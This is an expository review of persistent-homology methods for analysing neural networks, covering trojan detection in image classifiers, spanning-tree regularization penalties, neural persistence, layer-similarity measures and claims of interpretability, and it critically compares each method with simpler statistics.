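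A defender would normally have a few clean images and no triggered ones. To get enough inputs for the correlations, the method makes many copies of each image and changes one pixel, or a small patch, in each copy. Changing one pixel usually affects activations far less than switching to another image. If the copies of ten images all enter one set of correlations, they therefore act almost like a sample of ten, and the standard error of the correlation between two unrelated neurons would be about 0.33. The detector can still work, because it needs only a consistent difference between the two groups. But Zheng and colleagues' theorem that the diagrams converge to the true ones assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't apply to these copies.

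The detector has four rivals:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes a network's predictions when added to images.
- DFTND compares a late layer's response to clean and adversarial images.
- Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) learns a few artificial images to which clean and trojaned networks respond differently.
- The correlation baseline uses eight numbers computed from the correlation matrix without persistent homology.

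The first five rows below cover networks that Zheng and colleagues trained themselves. The last two cover networks from TrojAI, a competition backed by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which networks classify synthetic traffic signs. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | ULP | Correlation baseline | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
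| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, correctly labelled triggers | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | not tested | 0.87 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | not tested | 0.69 |

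In the fifth row, the attacker adds triggers only to images that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong. The correlation baseline also detects this attack perfectly. On the TrojAI DenseNets, the persistence detector's accuracy was 62%, compared with 63% for ULP.

Each test set was small. Zheng and colleagues held out a fifth of the networks (24 out of 120, for example) and repeated the split five times.

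### New triggers and later tests

In the first four rows, every trojaned network has the same λ-shaped trigger, and the detector is trained and tested on the same architecture. These scores therefore measure how well it recognizes a trigger and architecture it has seen in training. The TrojAI networks are a harder test because their triggers are randomly generated polygons. Performance there was lower, especially on DenseNets, though the images and networks also changed. Zheng and colleagues do not test the detector on an architecture it wasn't trained on, so it is unknown whether the signal transfers between architectures.

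In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) tested a detector that does not use topology on TrojAI networks. It uses only final-layer activations and looks for components that a new network shares with known trojaned ones. Its AUC was 0.87 to 0.89 on ResNet-50 and 0.85 to 0.86 on DenseNet-121. Hossain and Oates did not test the persistence detector, and the two papers split the networks differently, but the gap between the two detectors' results on DenseNets is large.

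The rival detectors also did much better in their tests. On ResNet-50, Neural Cleanse reached 0.74 and ULP at least 0.81, whereas Zheng and colleagues report 0.56 and 0.62 for TrojAI ResNets. Zheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with its default settings and, to save time, trained ULP on a random batch of 500 networks. These choices probably explain some of the persistence detector's lead in the table.

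In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) applied the same construction to networks with other faults, which bears on whether the signal is specific to backdoors. They trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70 on each of six "unlearnable" versions, in which tiny changes to the images prevent a network from learning useful features. In all six cases, the average lifetime of loops differed significantly from that of the clean networks.

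Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained networks to recognize attributes such as blonde hair in photographs of faces. They trained some networks in the ordinary way, and these relied partly on gender. They trained others with a method meant to prevent this. For all ten attributes, the ordinary networks had longer-lived loops on average. For blonde hair, the five longest lifetimes averaged 0.138 in the ordinary networks and 0.088 in the others. The training method itself may account for some of this difference, since the two groups differed in both method and bias.

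Dolatabadi and colleagues see a common signature of "shortcut learning", in which a network relies on an easy clue instead of the intended one. This is a drawback for detecting backdoors, because a long-lived loop could equally come from a biased network that nobody attacked.

Most research on backdoor detection uses methods other than correlation graphs, including the two main strategies that Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) name in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on IARPA's programme. One looks for anomalies in a network's weights, and the other works backward to reconstruct the trigger. Reese and colleagues judge reconstruction arguably the most successful in the competition, and find that methods built for images often fail on language. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (2021) does use topology, but applies it to the reconstructed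 trigger instead of the neurons.

### Turning a spanning tree into a penalty

In the MNIST backdoor experiment, trojaned networks had lower average deaths than clean networks, yet both groups scored about 99% on ordinary test images. Lower average deaths therefore don't always come with worse generalization, although scores this high leave little room for a difference.

The competition networks had pointed the other way, with higher deaths accompanying smaller generalization gaps. Ballester and colleagues tested whether raising the deaths during training would help. They add a penalty R to the usual classification loss, so that training minimizes

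loss + ωR,

where ω sets the penalty's strength. They define two penalties on the deaths y in dimension 0, which are the weights of the minimum spanning tree:

T₁ = −Σ y

T₂ = −½ · mean(y) + ½ · sd(y)

Minimizing T₁ raises the sum of the deaths, while minimizing T₂ raises their average and makes them more equal. In the earlier example with distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 between three neurons, the tree has edges of weight 0.1 and 0.4, so T₁ is −0.5 and T₂ is −0.125 + 0.075 = −0.05. Neither penalty acts directly on the correlation of the pair at distance 0.5, because no edge in the tree joins that pair.

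Gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in each weight alters the loss. Edges enter or leave the spanning tree abruptly, but only when the order of the distances changes. If no two distances are equal, a sufficiently small change in the weights preserves that order, so each death remains the distance of the same edge and varies smoothly.

For an edge between neurons with activation vectors x and y, subtract each vector's mean. Let x̂ and ŷ be the results scaled to length 1, and let ‖x‖ be the length of x before scaling. The correlation changes with x at the rate

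(ŷ − corr · x̂) / ‖x‖.

If the correlation is positive, a training step moves x in the opposite direction. The chain rule then converts this into changes to the network's weights, as with any other loss. When two distances change order, one edge may replace another in the tree, and the next step uses the new tree.

This rate has length √(1 − corr²)/‖x‖, so the penalty's push weakens as two neurons become more redundant. A pair with a correlation of 0.99 gets about a seventh of the push that an uncorrelated pair of the same size gets, and exact duplicates get none.

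Ballester and colleagues prove that both penalties are smooth on an open, dense set of activation vectors, and they conclude that training need not check for the exceptions. These include ties between distances and correlations of exactly zero. In practice, however, it is not rare for a ReLU neuron to output zero for a whole batch of images. This is also an exception, because the neuron's correlations are then undefined, and small changes to the weights may not make its output nonzero.

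### What the penalties did to accuracy

Ballester and colleagues trained 11 architectures. Three are fully connected networks with 1,000 hidden neurons for MNIST. One of these uses dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. The other eight architectures are VGG-like networks for CIFAR-10 from the 2020 competition. Four of them have convolutional layers of width 256 and four have layers of width 512.

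The correlations and the tree were recomputed for each batch of 256 images. The MNIST graphs include all non-input neurons, while the CIFAR-10 graphs include all output neurons but only the most active 0.5% of neurons in each hidden layer.

They compared T₁ and T₂ with two standard penalties on weight size, l₁ and l₂, and with a penalty equal to the average absolute correlation over all pairs of neurons in the graph. For each penalty they tried nine strengths, from 0.000001 to 100, and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on a separate validation set. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the CIFAR-10 networks averaged by width.

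| Penalty | MNIST, three hidden layers | Same with dropout | MNIST, five hidden layers | CIFAR-10, width 256 | CIFAR-10, width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 50.1 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| T₁ | 92.8 | 54.7 | 88.3 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| T₂ | 92.3 | 54.0 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| l₁ | 91.4 | 53.6 | 87.0 | 68.2 | 67.9 |
| l₂ | 91.9 | 53.1 | 87.8 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| All pairs | 92.3 | 53.0 | 88.1 | 68.0 | 68.4 |

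The largest gain, about 25 points on the five-layer MNIST network, is weak evidence about correlations because every penalty produced nearly the same gain. All the MNIST scores are also low. Classifying digits just by matching their pixels is about 95% accurate, so a network that scores 64% probably failed to train properly.

The selection procedure may explain this gain. Each penalty had nine attempts, from which the researchers kept the best, while training without a penalty had one. If some runs fail by chance, the best of nine will beat a single run even when the penalty has no effect. (At a strength of 0.000001, several of the penalties are close to absent.)

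The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. There, l₁, l₂ and the all-pairs penalty also had nine attempts each, but they beat training without a penalty by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on average. T₁ gained 1.3 points and T₂ gained 1.5, which seems to be more than selection alone provides. Both gained more in the wider networks (2.2 points for T₁ and 2.0 for T₂) than in the narrower ones (0.4 and 1.1). This would be expected if wide networks have more redundant neurons to separate, though they also have more neurons in the graph.

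### The tree against all pairs

The comparison with the all-pairs penalty matters most for judging whether topology helps. Both kinds of penalty lower correlations among the same neurons, but T₁ and T₂ act only on the edges of the spanning tree. If the tree added nothing, the all-pairs penalty should do about as well as T₁ and T₂.

T₂ did better than using all pairs on all eight CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.5 to 2.1 points, averaging 1.2. T₁ did better on six of the eight, with an average lead of 1.0. On the MNIST networks the differences were smaller, and T₂ did not always do better. Across all 11 networks, a rank-based test against all pairs gave p = 0.036 for T₂ and p = 0.159 for T₁.

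The evidence for an advantage is moderate. Each accuracy comes from one selected training run, so the table doesn't show how much a score would vary if the same network were retrained. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points from the choice of images alone. The eight CIFAR-10 networks are also closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

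Ballester and colleagues interpret the advantage as a sign that some redundancy is useful. They suggest that the all-pairs penalty removes too much of it, while the tree penalties leave many correlations unpenalized. They cite neuroscience studies in which redundancy seems to help the brain.

Noise could also explain why the tree penalty does better than the all-pairs penalty, even if redundancy is useless. In a batch of 256 images, two unrelated neurons have an average absolute correlation of about 0.05 by chance. If most pairs are unrelated, the all-pairs penalty acts mostly on chance correlations that differ from one batch to the next. The shrinking gradient makes this worse because it is larger for each unrelated pair than for a near-duplicate pair. A tree on a thousand neurons has only 999 edges, chosen for strong correlation, so a larger share of its penalty acts on real similarities.

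The comparison also does not show that a tree is necessary. The tree contains every neuron's strongest correlation, and these correlations make up at least half of its edges, since at most two neurons can share one. Penalising only these correlations would therefore do much the same thing without persistent homology, and testing this would separate the benefit of the tree from the benefit of concentrating on close neighbours. Penalising the 999 highest correlations overall would also be a useful comparison, because these might all lie within one tight cluster, whereas the tree reaches every neuron.

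### Did raising the deaths improve generalization?

Adding T₁ or T₂ to the loss probably raised test accuracy on these CIFAR-10 networks by one or two points. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that a change in the diagram caused the gain. Ballester and colleagues do not report the average death in the finished networks, so the size of the change in the diagram is unknown. They also do not report training accuracy, so the gain could have come from a smaller generalization gap or from a better fit to the training data with the gap unchanged.

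The penalties can also change other properties of a network. Rarely active neurons tend to have low correlations, so the benefit could come from sparser activity. On CIFAR-10, only the most active 0.5% of hidden neurons in each layer enter the graph, so a neuron that becomes less active than the others can drop out of the graph and no longer be penalized. The output neurons are always in the graph, so the penalties also act directly on the network's predictions and may change their confidence.

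Measuring the deaths, the gap and the sparsity at every penalty strength would help to separate these explanations. The case for the diagram would be much stronger if the gap shrank steadily as the deaths rose among networks with equally sparse activity. Ballester and colleagues already trained networks at nine strengths of each penalty, and this analysis could use them.

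## Tests against simpler statistics

Computing a persistence diagram takes far more work than computing an average or a variance. The extra work is justified only if the diagram contains useful information that simpler statistics don't. Researchers have examined whether it does most closely for neural persistence, a measure computed from a network's weights.

### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, define a single number for the structural complexity of a fully connected network. It uses the static graph, so no input passes through the network. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the network, which puts all the scaled weights between 0 and 1. In the graph between two consecutive layers, every birth is 1 and the deaths are the scaled weights w on the maximum spanning tree. Neural persistence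 is

NP = (1 + Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p).

The 1 inside the brackets stands for the component that never dies. Below, p is 2. In a graph with n neurons, NP cannot exceed (n − 1)^(1/p). Dividing by this bound makes layers of different sizes easier to compare, and averaging the normalized values over all layers gives the value for the whole network.

Suppose the two-by-two layer from the first section, with weights 0.5, −1, 3 and 0.2, is the entire network. The scaled weights are 0.17, 0.33, 1 and 0.07, and the tree contains the first three. NP is √(1 + 0.69 + 0.44 + 0), or about 1.46, and dividing by √3 gives 0.84. The value is high when most neurons have only weak connections compared with the strongest connection in the network.

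Rieck and colleagues use neural persistence to decide when to stop training. After an initial waiting period, they check its value every quarter of an epoch and stop once it has failed to rise for a set number of epochs. Engineers usually apply a similar rule to the loss on held-out validation data. Neural persistence needs only the weights, so using it instead would free that data for training. On Fashion-MNIST, they simulated 625 combinations of the waiting period and the number of epochs without a rise, over 100 training runs. Their rule stopped training half an epoch earlier than validation loss on average, and test accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower.

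The rule was less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 it sometimes stopped training up to 15 epochs later than validation loss did, out of a maximum of 80, and on a convolutional layer it lowered accuracy by up to 4 points. High neural persistence also doesn't indicate an accurate network. Among small networks that started training with high neural persistence and finished with values between 0.90 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from 9.8% to 86.3%.

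Rieck and colleagues compared neural persistence with two simpler statistics. A stopping rule based on the norm of all the weights never triggered, which they take as a sign that neural persistence captures information hidden in the full set of weights. They also found that neural persistence could separate well-trained single-layer networks from badly trained ones, while the clustering coefficient, a standard graph statistic, could not. This second comparison is a weak test, because the coefficient usually counts triangles and the graph between two layers has none.

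Stopping when the training loss levelled off was a stronger alternative. It also needs no validation data, and it gave similar test accuracy after less training, except when training data were very scarce. Rieck and colleagues advise against using the training loss because its stability depends on the batch size.

### How much of it is variance

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, worked out which properties of the weights determine the measure. Each neuron's strongest connection always belongs to the maximum spanning tree, because it is the first edge to reach that neuron. Neural persistence therefore depends mainly on the largest scaled weight in each row and each column of the weight matrix. Using these maxima in place of the tree gives a lower bound:

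L = (Σ over rows (1 − row maximum)^p + Σ over columns (1 − column maximum)^p)^(1/p).

On 10,000 random matrices with 50 to 500 rows and columns, L was within about 1% of neural persistence on average. For most matrices of this size, calculating L from the maxima therefore gives nearly the same value, without the need for persistent homology.

The maxima depend on the variance of the scaled weights and on how the weights are arranged in the matrix, but only the arrangement reflects the network's structure. If nearly all the weights are small compared with the largest one in the network, the variance is low, the maxima are low and neural persistence is high. Neural persistence also rises if the large weights all lead to a few neurons, because the other neurons in that layer then have only weak connections.

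To separate the effect of the weights' variance from that of their arrangement, Girrbach and colleagues shuffled the entries of trained weight matrices, which preserves the variance but destroys any arrangement. They used fully connected networks with two to four layers of weights, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST (which adds handwritten letters). They ran training 20 times for each of 72 combinations of dataset and settings. They also trained linear classifiers, which have a single layer of weights.

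In the linear classifiers, shuffling changed neural persistence a great deal. The change was also statistically significant in the first layer of the deeper networks in 60 of the 72 combinations. In later layers, none of the 144 tests found a difference, and the changes were mostly below 0.02, about as large as the variation between training runs. The tests treated the original and shuffled matrices as unrelated samples, although each shuffled matrix corresponds to an original. A paired test might have detected consistent changes, but they would still be small.

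When arrangement is excluded, variance is the main remaining factor. For each combination of settings, Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to neural persistence against the logarithm of the variance of the scaled weights. R² ranged from 93% to almost 100%.

These figures need some care, because neural persistence and the variance of the scaled weights both depend on the largest weight in the network. If that weight doubled and the others stayed the same, every other scaled weight would halve. In a large network the variance would fall to about a quarter, and neural persistence would rise. The 20 networks behind each fit differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so the largest weight may be one of the main differences between them. If anything, this would weaken the case for neural persistence, because the measure would then reflect the size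 of one extreme weight more than the complexity of the network.

Variance also worked as a stopping rule. It stopped training 1.3 to 2.3 epochs later than neural persistence, depending on the dataset, with test accuracy higher by at most 0.02 points. This seems to conflict with Rieck and colleagues' finding that a stopping rule based on the norm of the weights never triggered. The scaling may explain the difference, since the norm of unscaled weights can keep growing throughout training. The stopping task is also undemanding, since average accuracies under neural persistence, variance and validation loss were within about 0.2 points of each other.

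Neural persistence is still useful in linear classifiers and first layers, where the arrangement of weights matters. Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even after contacting Rieck and colleagues and using their code to compute the measure. The discrepancy is unresolved. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the networks were trained differently, so variance might not match neural persistence on the original networks.

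### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which makes two changes. It first standardizes each layer, subtracting the layer's mean weight and dividing by the standard deviation, before taking absolute values and scaling as before. It then considers paths through the whole network instead of single layers. For each input neuron a and output neuron b, it finds the path whose weakest connection is as strong as possible:

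S(a, b) = max over paths of (min over the connections in the path).

If one path has connections of 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 0.4, the entry is 0.4. The neural persistence formula then applies to the table S as if it were the weight matrix of a single layer.

The new measure showed no clear relation to the variance of the weights, but as a stopping rule it was no better than neural persistence or variance. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to judge from a network's weights alone how well it generalizes, or even whether it has finished training.

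They had more success when they replaced each weight with the edge weight from the activation graph, which gives every input its own table S and its own diagram. They used these diagrams to detect batches that contain corrupted images, by testing whether the batch's features are distributed differently from those of clean images. They compared this method with Lacombe and colleagues' Topological Uncertainty score and with two methods that use no topology. One uses the network's class probabilities. The other, MAGDiff, measures how far all the edge weights in the last layer of the activation graph lie from the average for each class.

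The table shows the percentage of corrupted 100-image batches that each method detected. The figures combine several strengths of corruption and several proportions of corrupted images.

| Images and corruption | Class probabilities | MAGDiff | Topological Uncertainty | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur | 11.8 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 18.9 | 38.5 | 31.3 | 50.9 |
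| CIFAR-10, blackened pixels | 36.6 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 5.3 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 27.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, blur | 9.6 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise | 43.1 | 32.8 | 16.1 | 40.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, blackened pixels | 35.4 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 54.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, uniform noise | 29.0 | 21.1 | 8.5 | 31.8 |
| MNIST, blur | 7.2 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 65.0 | 51.3 | 37.2 | 79.2 |
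| MNIST, blackened pixels | 66.8 | 66.0 | 62.3 | 58.1 |
| MNIST, uniform noise | 47.8 | 38.6 | 21.3 | 64.7 |

Topological Uncertainty did worse than MAGDiff in nine of the 12 rows and worse than the class probabilities in seven. This is a harder test than the one Lacombe and colleagues ran, which compared Topological Uncertainty with a single confidence value that often ranked inputs in the wrong order. For these corruptions, the spanning trees built from each layer's edge weights were usually less informative than the last layer's unmodified weights.

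Deep graph persistence did best in eight rows, sometimes by a wide margin, so topology can help. But much of its advantage over Topological Uncertainty may come from ordinary rescaling. Girrbach and colleagues tested its two changes, standardizing the layers and using whole paths, separately on MNIST with Gaussian noise. Standardizing alone raised the detection rate of Topological Uncertainty from 37.2% to 75.1%, and using whole paths alone raised it to 67.7%. The full method reached 79.2%, so either change alone gives most of the gain. MAGDiff and the class probabilities had no similar adjustment.

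The choice of corruptions also favours the new method. It was worse than its rivals at detecting rotated and enlarged images, which Girrbach and colleagues left out of the main comparison to concentrate on noise.

### From weights to correlations

The result about variance does not apply directly to correlation graphs. Correlation removes the scale of each neuron's activations, so one extreme value cannot rescale the whole graph as one extreme weight does. The shuffling tests also concern weights, so they do not show whether the arrangement of correlations matters.

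The reason for suspicion applies to both methods. In dimension 0, both reduce a graph to the edge weights of a spanning tree. Among the persistence summaries, averages and standard deviations best predicted the generalization gap, and individual long-lived features predicted it poorly. Such averages could easily reflect a simpler property of the correlations.

The obvious candidate is the mean absolute correlation over all pairs of neurons. Another is the spectrum of the correlation matrix, meaning its eigenvalues, which describe how much of the neurons' joint variation lies along each independent direction. A common way to summarize a spectrum is to estimate the effective number of directions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues. For a correlation matrix of n neurons this simplifies to

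n / (1 + (n − 1)m),

where m is the mean squared correlation over all pairs. If 3,000 neurons have a mean squared correlation of 0.01, they vary along about 97 effective directions. This takes no spanning tree, no triangles and no choice of persistence summary.

Two groups of neurons can have the same persistence diagram but differ in these statistics. The earlier chain of ten neurons has the same dimension-0 diagram as ten equally close neurons, but its mean absolute correlation is 0.75 instead of 0.98. Two groups can also have the same mean but different diagrams. If four neurons form two perfectly correlated pairs, with no correlation between the pairs, their mean absolute correlation is 1/3 and their deaths are 0, 0 and 1. Four neurons with a correlation of 1/3 between every two have the same mean, but all three deaths are 2/3. The diagram and the mean can therefore each miss differences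 that the other captures, and only an experiment can settle which differences matter for generalization.

The right experiment would test whether adding persistence summaries to depth and the mean correlation or spectrum improves predictions of the generalization gap. It would use the competition networks that Ballester and colleagues studied, with some left out of the fit for testing.

An early result on LeNet suggests that simple counts can distinguish stages of training. According to the survey by Ballester and colleagues, Corneanu and colleagues first examined the correlation graph at a single threshold and counted its cliques, which are edges, triangles and larger groups of mutually linked neurons. These counts, which involve no births, deaths or holes, were small at the start of training, peaked when the network generalized best and fell again as it began to overfit. They distinguished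 the same stages as the later Betti curves, though again for only one kind of network.

In the controlled experiments, the trojan detector outperformed its correlation baseline, and the spanning-tree penalties outperformed the all-pairs penalty on CIFAR-10. Neither comparison involved predicting the generalization gap, but both are evidence that plain correlations don't always work as well as topological methods.

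### A direct comparison on fifteen networks

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the generalization studies lack, using weights instead of activations. Each neuron is a point positioned by its incoming weights, and the diagrams include loops, so the construction is closer to a correlation graph than neural persistence is.

Gogulapati trained networks with five hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST in three ways: with correct labels, with labels shuffled once, and with labels reshuffled every epoch. Five starting points for each gave 15 networks. In the third hidden layer, the total lifetime of the loops, averaged over training, was 4.36 with correct labels, 2.74 with one shuffle and 2.58 with repeated shuffling. Correct labels gave the highest value from all five starting points. (With five pairs, the exact test used cannot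 give a p-value below 0.0625, so the difference could not have reached the usual threshold.)

Simpler statistics might reveal a difference like this without a diagram. Gogulapati trained a classifier on measurements from each network's first five epochs to identify how the network had been trained. The conventional measurements included the training loss, distances between weight vectors and the largest singular values of the weight matrices.

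| Measurements | Networks identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 60.0% |
| Conventional measurements | 66.7% |
| Both | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The diagrams brought no detectable gain over the conventional measurements. The first two rows differ by a single network out of 15, which is too little to show that the conventional measurements are better.

The test was also unfavourable to topology. The classifier had 1,090 numbers from the diagrams and 94 conventional ones. It learned from only 12 networks at a time, and a larger set of features makes it easier to fit chance patterns. The achievable accuracy may also have been limited, because the two shuffled groups had little time to diverge in five epochs. A classifier that identified every correctly trained network but guessed between those groups would average 66.7%. Gogulapati draws no general conclusion against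 topology and suggests stronger baselines with matched geometry, more starting points and measurements of activations.

### Comparing layers by the shape of their inputs

Researchers often compare how similar two layers are, either within a network or between networks. Standard measures of this similarity, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), don't use topology. CKA checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues tested a measure based on persistence diagrams.

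A convolutional layer produces a vector of activations at each position in an image. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Purvine and colleagues keep only the vector with the largest norm, which gives 1,000 points per layer. They compute a Vietoris–Rips diagram from these points and compare layers by the sliced Wasserstein distance between their diagrams. Because each point represents an image, the results describe how a layer arranges images, not how its neurons correlate.

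A useful measure should not change much when someone retrains the same architecture from different random weights. Purvine and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks and compared the distances between layers of one network with the distances from that network's layers to those of another. The two sets of distances had an average correlation of 0.91, so the measure passed this test.

The measure should also detect when a layer loses important information. To test this, they removed more and more principal components, which are directions of variation in the data, from a layer's points. Removing one flattens the points along that direction. They then checked how many components they had to remove before the distance between the original and flattened layers exceeded the usual distance between the same layer in two separately trained networks. Below that threshold, the measure cannot distinguish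 the damage from the effect of retraining. The number depended heavily on the layer's depth, and they conclude that the measure fails the sensitivity test, as CKA had in earlier work.

Purvine and colleagues attribute the failure partly to keeping only one vector per image, whereas standard measures use the layer's full set of activations. They kept one vector because persistent homology requires so much computation. In their technical appendix, they say the comparison with CKA and similar measures is "not a head-to-head performance comparison", so it cannot show which measure is better.

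The points in a persistence diagram also carry no labels, so two layers could have identical diagrams even if one groups images of cats tightly and spreads out images of dogs while the other does the reverse. CKA would detect this difference because it compares the layers image by image.

The stability across training runs could also have a simple explanation. Births and deaths scale with the activations, so a layer with larger activations has a larger diagram. If the spread of activations in each layer of a ResNet-18 stays much the same after retraining, the average distance between points might reproduce much of the pattern. Running the same two tests on that average would show whether the diagrams add anything.

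## Tracing a diagram back to neurons: the interpretability claims

Each point in a persistence diagram comes from particular edges of the graph, so the diagram might help identify particular neurons. A simple average cannot do this, even if it predicts everything that the diagram does. Many researchers in this area say that their methods make networks more interpretable, but they use "interpretable" to make three different claims.

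One claim is that a diagram describes a network, so that networks trained in different ways have recognizably different diagrams. Songdechakraiwut and Wu make this claim, calling topological signals "an effective means of characterizing neural network functions". Another claim is that the diagram, or the graph behind it, predicts behaviour. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, write that "correlation topology carries recoverable behavioral signal" in models that answer questions about images. The most ambitious claim is that the graph explains what individual neurons do. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, say that their graph can detect "which neurons in the hidden layers are more likely to impact the prediction".

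Evidence that persistence diagrams can describe or predict something about a network doesn't show that they can explain it. Similarly, a thermometer can distinguish ill people from healthy ones without locating the infection. To explain anything about neurons, a researcher first has to trace a point in the diagram back to the neurons that produced it.

### From a point to an edge

Tracing a point back to neurons is fairly easy in dimension 0, because each finite point comes from one edge of the spanning tree. That edge joins two neurons, and adding it merges the two groups that contain them. In the earlier example with distances of 0.1 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C, the point (0, 0.4) comes from the edge BC, which merges the groups {A, B} and {C}. The software has to record the edge and the groups while it builds the tree.

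The neurons named for a death are less stable than its value, and the stability theorem covers only the value. Suppose the two closest pairs of neurons between two groups are at distances 0.300 and 0.301. A tiny error can swap their order, which changes the named neurons completely but moves the death by only about 0.001.

A low death leads to a testable prediction. If two neurons in the same layer are perfectly correlated on a set of inputs, the activation of one is α times that of the other plus a constant β. An engineer can then delete the first neuron, add α times its outgoing weights to those of the second, and add β times the deleted neuron's outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. The network's output on those inputs will not change. At a distance of 0.1 the correlation is 0.9, and the replacement fails to reproduce 1 − 0.81, or 19%, of the deleted neuron's variance. This would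 test the redundancy that Ballester and colleagues infer from spanning trees. It could show that two neurons are interchangeable, but not what either one does.

### From a point to a loop

Tracing a point in dimension 1 is harder because many loops can represent it. In the earlier ring, neurons A, B, C and D output a, (a + b)/√2, b and (b − a)/√2, and the diagram has one point in dimension 1, (0.293, 1). If a fifth neuron, E, outputs 2a, it is at distance 0 from A, 0.293 from B and D, and 1 from C.

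The diagram still has only the point (0.293, 1) in dimension 1, but there are now four loops around the hole. One runs through A, B, C and D, another through E, B, C and D, and two through all five neurons. The filled triangles ABE and ADE cover the area between these loops, so the four loops belong to the same homology class. Whether a program reports A, E or both depends on how it breaks ties and carries out its calculations.

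The problem arises even without exact copies. In the earlier ring of 18 neurons, spaced 10° apart, the point is (0.015, 0.5). At birth, the loop runs through all 18 neurons, but by r = 0.36, edges span up to 50° and four neurons are enough to go around the hole. There are 45 such sets of four, and no neuron belongs to all of them. A loop can even detour around a second hole and still represent the same point, provided the second hole opened earlier and fills no later.

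Researchers usually choose a loop by convention. In neuroscience, *Cliques and Cavities in the Human Connectome* (2016) uses minimal cycles, the shortest loops, to find which brain regions surround a hole. That narrows the choice but may not settle it, as the 45 loops show. Neuroscientists can also check whether a loop recurs from person to person, because the same regions exist in every brain. But hidden neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 17 in one trained network has no counterpart in another.

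It is safer to name only the neurons that appear in every shortest loop. In the five-neuron example these are B, C and D. The ring of 18 has no such neurons, so one can say only that the ring as a whole encloses a hole. The edges between early and late layers that Zheng and colleagues found in trojaned networks also depend on which loop the algorithm returned.

### Functional connectomes

In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu use a simpler construction that avoids the choice of loops. They build a complete graph on the neurons in a network's hidden fully connected layers (192 neurons in the MNIST networks, 384 in the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 ones). They weight each edge by the absolute correlation between its two neurons' activations on images not used in training, then remove edges, starting with the weakest.

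Removing an edge of the maximum spanning tree splits a component, and removing any other edge breaks a loop. A graph of M neurons therefore gives M − 1 numbers for components and (M − 1)(M − 2)/2 for loops. For the MNIST networks, these counts are 191 and 18,145.

The method doesn't fill in triangles, so it can compare graphs with thousands of neurons in about a second, but it also counts any three mutually correlated neurons as a loop. The two lists together contain every correlation in the graph, sorted by size, with those on the spanning tree in one list and the rest in the other.

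To compare two networks, Songdechakraiwut and Wu pair the sorted lists entry by entry and add up the squared differences. The loop list is 95 times as long as the component list for MNIST, so this is probably close to comparing two histograms of correlations. Repeating the comparison with all the correlations pooled into a single sorted list would show what the spanning tree adds, but they do not report doing this.

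They trained 20 networks without regularization (measures against overfitting), 20 with batch normalization (which rescales activations during training), 20 with dropout, and 20 with an l₂ penalty. They then clustered the 80 networks by their lists, without using the labels. In another experiment, they built a separate graph for each of the ten image classes in each network and clustered those graphs. The score is purity, the share of items that belong to the most common kind in their cluster. The last column gives the approximate score of random clusters of equal size.

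| What the clusters should separate | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four training methods | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Batch normalization and none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Dropout and none | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| l₂ penalty and none | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Ten image classes | 0.46–0.57 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.2 |

(Songdechakraiwut and Wu give 0.1 as the random score for ten classes. But in a random cluster of 20 graphs the most common class has about four members, not two.)

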